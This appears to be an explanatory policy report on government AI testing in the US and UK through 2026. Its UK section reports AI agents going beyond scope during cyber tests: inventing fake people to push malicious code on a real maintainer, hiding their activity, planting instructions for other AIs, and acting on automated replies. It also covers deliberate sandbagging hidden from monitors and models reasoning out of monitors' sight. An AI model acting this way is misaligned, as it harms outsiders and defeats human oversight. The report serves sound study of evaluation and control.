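NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, separately from the US centre. Researchers can submit questions from their own field to learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to see how they compare with others on the same data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* says the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, using models that work with both images and text. The programme mostly tests whether models are useful, so it complements the US centre's tests for dangerous abilities.

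DualChem, a benchmark released on 28 October 2026, is closer to the centre's security work. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, built it under a February 2025 research agreement, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Its 600 questions cover topics such as designing molecules and making substances, all of which have both harmless and harmful uses. Earlier chemistry tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

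Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from experts' judgements. The models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

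The refusal result is probably the more useful one for policy. Scale also wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but correct answers do not show that; researchers would have to compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources. Scale's independence is also in question, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. The government would be better protected if its own staff, or the British institute, checked the questions and repeated some of the scoring.

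Sending a private test question to a model on its developer's computers may reveal the question to the developer, but the developer does not want to give the government a copy of the model. In spring 2026, according to NIST's list of the centre's work, CAISI signed a research agreement on confidential testing with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without handing it over. OpenMined does not make frontier models, so the agreement could give the centre a new testing method but no additional model to test.

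### Procurement

Under its March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), CAISI will help the agency choose and interpret benchmarks and try models in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Smith's *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that CAISI will support tools for measuring performance after an agency starts using a system. Testing in real use matters because a model that does well on a benchmark may do badly with an agency's own documents.

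The agreement does not oblige companies to do anything. At about the same time, however, GSA published a draft contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate AI systems it buys. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". A company that signed such a contract would have to accept government tests, at least of the product it sold. Officials could also choose other subjects for testing, so they could use the clause for political purposes even if CAISI's methods were sound.

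Private customers can use contracts in the same way. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May workshop called for stronger terms on when suppliers must report incidents and who is responsible for what. Insurers may add to the pressure. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argues that benchmark results increasingly influence certification, compliance and insurance. The Box Commons is a small group, and its claim is only weak evidence of how common this influence is.

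### State law and the courts

A state can reward companies for following voluntary guidelines. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that find their own violations and substantially follow NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework. The profile is a general risk document, so following AI 800-2 alone would not be enough to qualify for the defence. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned web page, also lists Colorado and Virginia as states with such protections, but the list is unreliable, since Virginia's governor vetoed that state's AI bill in 2025.

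California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, instead requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety plans. Developers can choose which practices to follow, but they can be penalised for a false or misleading account. A final version of AI 800-1 or 800-2 would be an obvious choice to cite in these plans.

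Courts could use guidelines when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that ignored well-known advice on misuse might find it harder to defend itself, although a draft would carry less weight than a final guideline or an adopted standard. Following common practice does not guarantee protection. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug companies supplied them. An AI company could similarly lose a case despite following a weak industry standard.

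### Should industry lead?

The companies that build frontier models know the most about how those models work and have access to them first. They can also agree on a technical method quickly. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within five months, long before NIST launched its agent initiative. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, urges governments to encourage industry-led standards, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

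But companies may leave some problems until later. The first version of the same protocol had no standard way for a service to check what an agent was authorised to do, and the developers added one in March 2025. NIST is trying to deal with this kind of problem across the industry through its identity work. A government agency can also bring in people whom a group of developers might not invite, such as the housing organisations that commented on AI 800-2.

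Government staff draft the US centre's guidelines and anyone can comment on them, so the objection that companies write their own rules is partly wrong. Companies still have more influence than most commenters. CAISI drew on its work with companies for AI 800-2, and members of an industry and research consortium gave feedback on the October incident practices. Developers also have an interest in advice that avoids expensive tests or launch delays.

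It is hard to see how much public comments change the guidelines, because CAISI does not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, although the public may be able to obtain them through disclosure rules. NIST was more open with the zero draft on testing and made submissions part of the public record. It should do the same for every guideline and say which major suggestions it rejected. Industry can reasonably lead on technical details such as how agents connect to other systems, but people outside the industry need a larger part in deciding which harms to test for, because those decisions affect them.

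## The UK institute's tests of cyber capability, 2025 and 2026

UK AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its staff began by questioning chatbots, moved on to puzzles in which a model breaks into a practice system, and now also simulate attacks on whole networks. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

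### The institute's place in government

UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but its closest partner in cyber work is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and advises businesses and the public on security. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute.

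UK AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC tells organisations how to protect themselves. They have published joint advice on how defenders can use frontier AI and prepare for attacks that use it. In its reports, UK AISI also directs readers to NCSC services such as Cyber Essentials, a scheme of basic protections against common online threats.

The institute has recruited senior staff from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff like these know how developers build and test models, which a government would struggle to learn from outside. They may also be more inclined to trust former colleagues, so it helps that the institute publishes much of its work.

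Developers voluntarily let UK AISI test models with the cyber filters switched off because they regard it as a trusted partner, and they can withdraw that access. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release tests in September 2026, the institute had no legal power to require access.

### How long a task a model can complete

UK AISI's main measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. Experts worked through more than a third of the institute's shorter cyber tasks while being timed, and experts estimated the times for the rest. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Staff compare a model's success rate with task length to estimate the length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

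Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This means the model would complete about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in the test. The figure does not measure how long the model itself takes.

To estimate the pace of progress, the institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. If H₀ is the time horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months, the time horizon after t months is:

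H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

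Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend, but the test was becoming too easy. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once staff removed the token limit. The models failed so rarely that the institute could not tell at what task length either would become less reliable, or whether progress had sped up again.

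The estimate of 4.7 months has other weaknesses. It is based on a small number of models, and experts have timed few attempts at the longest tasks. But leaving out any one model still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI calculated from software tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR uses different tasks and a slightly different selection of models, so the agreement is good evidence that the time horizon was doubling every four to five months up to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about what happened afterwards.

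The time horizon is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a released model. The institute allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple agent program, so that scores would be comparable over time. An attacker with more money and better tools could get further, but the developer's filters would block many of the requests the attacker would need to make. The measure is most useful for tracking how quickly the underlying ability is growing.

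### "The Last Ones"

The cyber range "The Last Ones" requires a whole attack on a simulated company network, whereas even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill at a time. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a person about 20 hours.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The table shows the results UK AISI published in April and May 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

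| Model | Published | "The Last Ones": attempts completed | "The Last Ones": average steps | "Cooling Tower": attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | None | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

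Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer version in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, chance could easily account for the difference. The result on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

The first version failed "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

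Both versions had the same public name, so a government's April test result can be outdated by May even if the developer has announced nothing new. UK AISI points out that later versions of the same model can noticeably change the institute's estimate of what frontier models can do. Testers should at least report which version they used and whether the public will get the same one.

The range is easier than a real company network in several ways:

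- the model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain;
- the network is small and contains weaknesses that the model can exploit;
- no defenders are watching, and much of the usual security software is missing;
- the model loses nothing by setting off alarms.

UK AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. This is still serious because many organisations have weak defences, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a bank. The institute plans to add monitoring, security software and a simulated response to attacks, partly because its undefended test networks will soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

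The low number of completed attempts could also make the models look weaker than they are, because staff limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. According to the AI Security Institute, open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber ability in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models from 2025.

### The July 2026 runs on the live internet

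In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times with the developers' cyber filters switched off, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of those runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

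| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

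The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public was suspicious of another piece of code and opened it in an isolated environment. The institute found no real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. It also says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because people's caution, rather than a technical barrier, stopped the agents.

The agents used the internet connection that staff had given them. They did not break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's own systems, so the people who set up the test bear more of the responsibility than they would for an escape.

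#### Why it happened

The task was difficult, and a mistake in the instructions made it harder. In some runs, agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. This only partly explains the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But nobody had told the agents what they could do on the open internet. The institute had not thought a rule about this necessary for models trained to behave well. The missing rule explains the behaviour but does not excuse it, because a human security tester would have understood that permission to attack a practice network does not cover deceiving a stranger.

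UK AISI accepts part of the blame. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its other evaluations already used detailed network controls, so staff could presumably have allowed the necessary downloads here and blocked most other traffic.

The institute also had a warning from its own findings on cheating, which it had published on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs. These findings were a good reason to restrict internet access before running another difficult cyber test.

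On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the first unsanctioned action had taken place up to three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching this test as it ran.

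#### What the runs show about the models

Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These percentages are unreliable as general rates. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The runs also involved unusual conditions and, in some cases, faulty instructions.

The models lacked the protections in ordinary customers' versions, and the institute knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The results are more relevant to a developer's own laboratory, or to a trusted organisation that receives a model with fewer filters, where an agent may have the same combination of a hard task, wide access and little supervision.

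It's also unclear whether some agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional scenario, and the institute calls its evidence on this mixed. The malicious code would have been just as dangerous to the maintainer if the agent had thought the project was fictional.

It is hard to believe that this incident was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected one. The institute does not sell models, and the incident exposed mistakes in its own work. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered the Mythos case its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

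#### What the institute changed

UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It published a 35-page technical report and asked METR for an independent review, although the two had not yet agreed on its scope. The institute is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

The AI Security Institute published a post on 1 October about security changes to its evaluations. Staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in its cyber tests. The institute is adding network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that each task has a legitimate solution.

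These controls will probably make the tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet. That loss of realism is acceptable, because a government tester should not expose strangers to an attack just to measure how dangerous a model is.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI used what it had learned to design a new test of whether a model will attack outside targets when it gets stuck on a difficult cyber challenge. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. In the scenario, internet access seems to have been left on by accident, and previous attempts at the challenge have failed. This time, other AI models simulated the websites, the software projects and the results of every command.

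OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra acted maliciously outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). In some of these runs, it wrote malicious code for an outside project or created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. In others, it first made legitimate contributions to win the developers' trust.

The instructions for those runs did not mention internet access. When staff ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals are about 9 to 15 per cent before the change and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent after it, so chance cannot explain the difference. An organisation that runs thousands of agents still could not rely on a clear rule alone.

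Astra's reasoning shows that it had usually considered scope. In a subset of runs that were more likely to lead it to exceed its scope, it considered scope every time and still often exceeded it. It asked the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases. In 27 per cent, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising that no person had replied.

The main doubt about the test is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they acted. UK AISI had begun further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the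 card.

#### A disagreement with OpenAI's results

OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it is more likely to respect the limits its users and developers set. One of OpenAI's own tests puts a tempting but forbidden server next to a very difficult cyber task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the server in 59.6 per cent of cases, and Astra never did.

On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out more unsanctioned activity in its simulation than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own test disagrees, but both may be accurate. OpenAI's test closely resembles the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company trained Astra after learning from earlier failures. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of situation without learning the general rule. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to Astra's card that finding no failures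 in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. The disagreement is a good reason for an outside body to design its own tests.

The released version of Astra also has protections that could interrupt such an attack. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions during tool use, and can pause or end a conversation. But the monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. UK AISI's simulation therefore shows a tendency in the model and does not measure how often customers would see a completed attack.

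### How the findings reach developers

OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 mentioned the government tests but left out their results. The Astra card has two sections on UK AISI's findings, with numbers and limitations, and OpenAI published it on the day of the model's release. Customers can now read a government body's criticism before they decide how to use a model.

One section covers the simulated attacks and a separate test in which UK AISI found no sabotage of AI safety research. The other covers monitoring, which developers often do by reading an AI agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. UK AISI examined whether Astra could work without that text or control what it contained.

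| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Samples in which the model followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

Both changes make monitoring harder. A model that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning leaves less for a monitor to read, and one that controls its reasoning text could hide things in it. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors. It warned that some of the maths problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the first figure too high.

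In OpenAI's own testing, staff told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it would do this unprompted. The result still matters to government testers, because a capability score is unreliable if the model underperforms on purpose.

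#### Which fixes followed

Neither section describes a change OpenAI made to Astra because of UK AISI's findings. The company had already extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. It cites UK AISI's result on unwritten reasoning alongside its own similar results and says it is looking for ways to reverse the trend.

The record was better in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic changed filters and product settings after the institute found ways round them. Those problems were easier to fix because a company can patch a filter in days. A tendency to ignore the limits of a task may require more training, and there is little time for that just before a launch. Customers can reduce the problem by stating the limits clearly, which removed most of the bad behaviour in the test.

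UK AISI again had little time for testing and could not finish its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks with tools, the use that matters most for cyber attacks. It also found that the readable summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in up to 80 per cent of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute intends to rely on such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, which would require OpenAI to fix the problem.

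The card's outside results on Astra's ability to carry out cyber attacks come from Irregular, a private company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's specialists reported that Astra broke into a hardened operating system in their laboratory. These tests address the question that "The Last Ones" leaves open, but they come from the developer and a company working with it. Tests on a government range with active defences would be a useful check on both sets of results.

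### Why the US centre appears less often

The Astra card has sections on outside tests by UK AISI, Irregular and two non-government research groups, Apollo Research and SecureBio, but none on tests by the US centre. The US centre's much smaller budget and staff are probably not the main reason. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. These figures count different things over different periods, but they don't suggest that the US centre was doing little testing.

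The choice of subjects seems to matter more. Both UK sections in the Astra card are about whether the model stays within its limits and whether people can monitor it. UK AISI has research teams dedicated to these questions. The US centre's 2025 task list focuses on demonstrable national security risks and does not include loss of human control, so the centre has less reason to produce this kind of result.

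Secrecy probably explains much of the rest. The US centre can test models in classified settings with defence and intelligence agencies, and companies cannot publish classified findings in their system cards. UK AISI also withholds some results, especially in biology, but it regularly publishes cyber scores under its own name.

Differences in access explain less, because both centres have tested unreleased models with reduced safeguards. In 2025 both also received detailed information about how the safeguards worked.

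The number of mentions is also a poor measure of influence, because the developer writes the system card and decides which outside findings to include. A company could change a model in response to a confidential American report without any public record of it, or devote a whole section to a British finding and change nothing before launch.

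## April to August 2026: the US agreements, the executive order and the role of the NSA

Confidential testing in the United States expanded in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with three more developers. Officials had become more worried about what attackers could do with AI models, partly because of Anthropic's Mythos. Four weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that created a separate route for testing models' cyber capabilities. The order does not mention CAISI and gives the most important decision to the director of the NSA.

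### The agreements of 5 May

The new agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to follow the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so it now had agreements with five leading developers. The announcement did not mention Meta, which also builds frontier models.

CAISI can test models from these companies before and after release, including in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from other agencies can comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that the centre has led since 2024. The tests are meant to encourage companies to improve their products and to inform officials about "the state of international AI competition". NIST did not list the second aim in 2024. The announcement describes any product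 improvements as voluntary and sets no minimum testing period or deadline for delivering a model.

NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but did not list them. The figure seems to include tests done both before and after release, so it is not a count of models that CAISI examined before launch. It is unclear whether it includes tests of the Chinese models, which CAISI could download without an agreement. The reports CAISI had published by then, on models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek V4 Pro, covered only a few of these evaluations.

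Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website. The announcement had named the companies and described the plan to test their models before release. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that on 11 May the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department gave no reason. Secrecy is not an obvious explanation, because NIST's text of 5 May contains no test results or technical details.

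There is no sign that it cancelled the agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that CAISI was still operating, and in July two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. The agreement with Anthropic also continued, even though the administration had removed the company from a Pentagon AI contract over alleged safety-related constraints.

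### What Executive Order 14409 requires

According to Axios, news reports the day before CAISI's announcement had suggested that the White House might introduce some kind of clearance for new models. The order that Trump signed on 2 June did not do so. Most of it is about defending computer networks, and only section 3 deals with testing frontier models.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems | 2 July |
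| Pentagon | Prioritise the cyber defence of its own systems | 2 July |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Issue binding directives and guidance for civilian agencies, expand AI-based defences, and help states and infrastructure operators get cyber tools | 2 July |
| Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse through which government and companies coordinate the search for software weaknesses and the distribution of patches | 2 July |
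| Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects software weaknesses | 2 July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified cyber benchmark and design a voluntary framework with developers | 1 August |
| Director of the NSA | Decide the threshold for a covered frontier model, and probably which models pass it | 1 August |
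| Attorney General | Prioritise prosecutions for computer crimes that involve AI | None |

The National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, has a consulting role in several of these tasks. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

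### The classified benchmark and the threshold

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes the threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not specify a score, a task or an amount of computing power, so developers cannot tell from the public text whether a model is covered. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

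Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI's tests in biology and chemistry remain important because section 3 contains no equivalent for those dangers.

It is not entirely clear who leads the work. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service puts the NSA first for the benchmark but the Treasury first for the voluntary framework. The order gives both jobs jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA and names no leader, but only the NSA's director has a separate power to decide. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The order does not require the director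 to consult the Commerce Department.

### Thirty days and the trusted partners

Under the voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a period before public release, but the release to trusted partners and the public release may be far apart.

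If a developer plans to let selected banks and power companies use a new model from 1 October, the government could have the model from 1 September. The order sets no waiting period before a general release, which might come in November or never. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could hand over the model two days before its partners received it and still comply, although testers could learn much less in that time.

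The middle stage gives defenders a head start. A power company can use a capable model to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before attackers have the same tool. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies a tension in the policy, since the same skills could help an attacker. An untrustworthy or poorly secured partner could expose the model to the attackers the scheme is meant to stay ahead of.

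Developers and the government are to choose the partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing them. CISA must also help smaller organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the partners are mainly large companies, CISA's work could matter more for the organisations with the weakest defences.

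### What is voluntary, and what CAISI has to do

A developer does not have to submit a model, ask whether it is covered or wait for an answer. Joining the clearinghouse is also voluntary for companies. The government agencies must carry out their tasks, and civilian agencies must follow CISA's binding directives.

The ban on mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, so agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the order fits with the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a powerful model, and how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer that has seen the government make such a demand of a competitor may decide that declining a voluntary review is too risky.

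The order also gives companies no legal rights, so a developer could not use it to sue the government over a designation it disputed or a leak during the review.

The order gives CAISI no task. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, about the benchmark and the framework, and to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". CAISI could contribute in either way but is not guaranteed a role. Yet in its announcement of 5 May, NIST had called the centre industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. Developers with a powerful new model now had two places to take it, and the order does not specify how the two should relate.

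The Congressional Research Service identifies several ways the new route could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems would also hold details of many companies' models, which would make those systems attractive targets for spies and criminals. Companies that take part may face questions about how they built and trained their models and what their own attack tests found.

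### The August framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended a White House meeting about the framework. Forlini reported that the companies were reviewing a current draft and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Perhaps officials had finished a version by the deadline but were still willing to change it.

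The administration chose not to publish the framework, although the order does not classify it. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does classify the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, but the administration could publish the procedure while withholding the test questions and the threshold.

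Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people. Nolan (2026) collected several of their accounts for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The table separates these accounts from the public text of the order.

| Subject | In the order | Reported in August 2026 | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks | The threshold and the meaning of the reported terms |
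| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch | The start date and any minimum period |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration | Which offices, and whether CAISI is one |
| Protection of models | Rules on confidentiality, security, insiders, intellectual property and use | High-security environments, with detailed records of access | The rules themselves |
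| Trusted partners | Developers and government choose them together | – | The names and the criteria |

The order sets the threshold by cyber capability and, unlike the reported definition, does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. If the framework covers only closed models, an American company could publish the weights of an equally capable model without being asked to submit it. That is a serious gap because publication is irreversible. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer their models in any case.

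Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exclusion would help them. They would have fewer obstacles before launch, but customers might prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval. Nolan reports that some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models.

Asking for nearly finished models is also a compromise. An early version can be a poor guide to the released product, as happened with o1 in 2024, while a finished model leaves less time to fix anything the reviewers find.

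Another reported provision would limit access to submitted models by "employees". Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict a company's internal use of its model during the review. It could also mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders. The first reading would make the framework much more demanding, particularly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July with the help of an unreleased model.

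Critics objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdens on industry, saw a "de facto licensing regime" emerging. His description goes further than the order's text, but outsiders cannot check it against the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the testing metrics and the date companies would start using the framework were also undisclosed.

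### The NSA as a tester

The NSA began organising its AI security work before the US centre opened. Its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, according to the Associated Press's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The new centre became part of an existing NSA centre that works with private industry and international partners to protect defence companies from foreign attackers.

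Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. In it, he told the NSA's director and other officials to work with industry, through the AI Security Center, on protecting data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include joint testing. By October the NSA had renamed the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the agency was also planning a wider reorganisation, with a mission centre for AI that would be fully running in January 2027.

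The memorandum also calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same ability to attack computers that it assesses in a model. That gives the agency a good reason to measure the ability accurately, but a developer could reasonably ask what else the NSA might do with a model during the 30 days. The order requires the framework to include limits on use, but their content is secret.

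### Civilian and security-agency testing

Security agencies know things about attackers that a civilian tester may not. They can build a test around a method that a foreign government is using, or around a weakness that isn't public. They also have the secure buildings, cleared staff and computers to run such tests. There are strong reasons to keep the NSA's test tasks secret, because publishing them would reveal the method or weakness, and developers might train their models on the answers.

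A civilian centre can explain how it reached a result, as CAISI did for DeepSeek, so others can check the work and question the choice of benchmarks. Scientists and companies cannot do this with a classified score. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts the secrecy of the new arrangements with the public-facing work of NIST and CAISI, which are civilian bodies.

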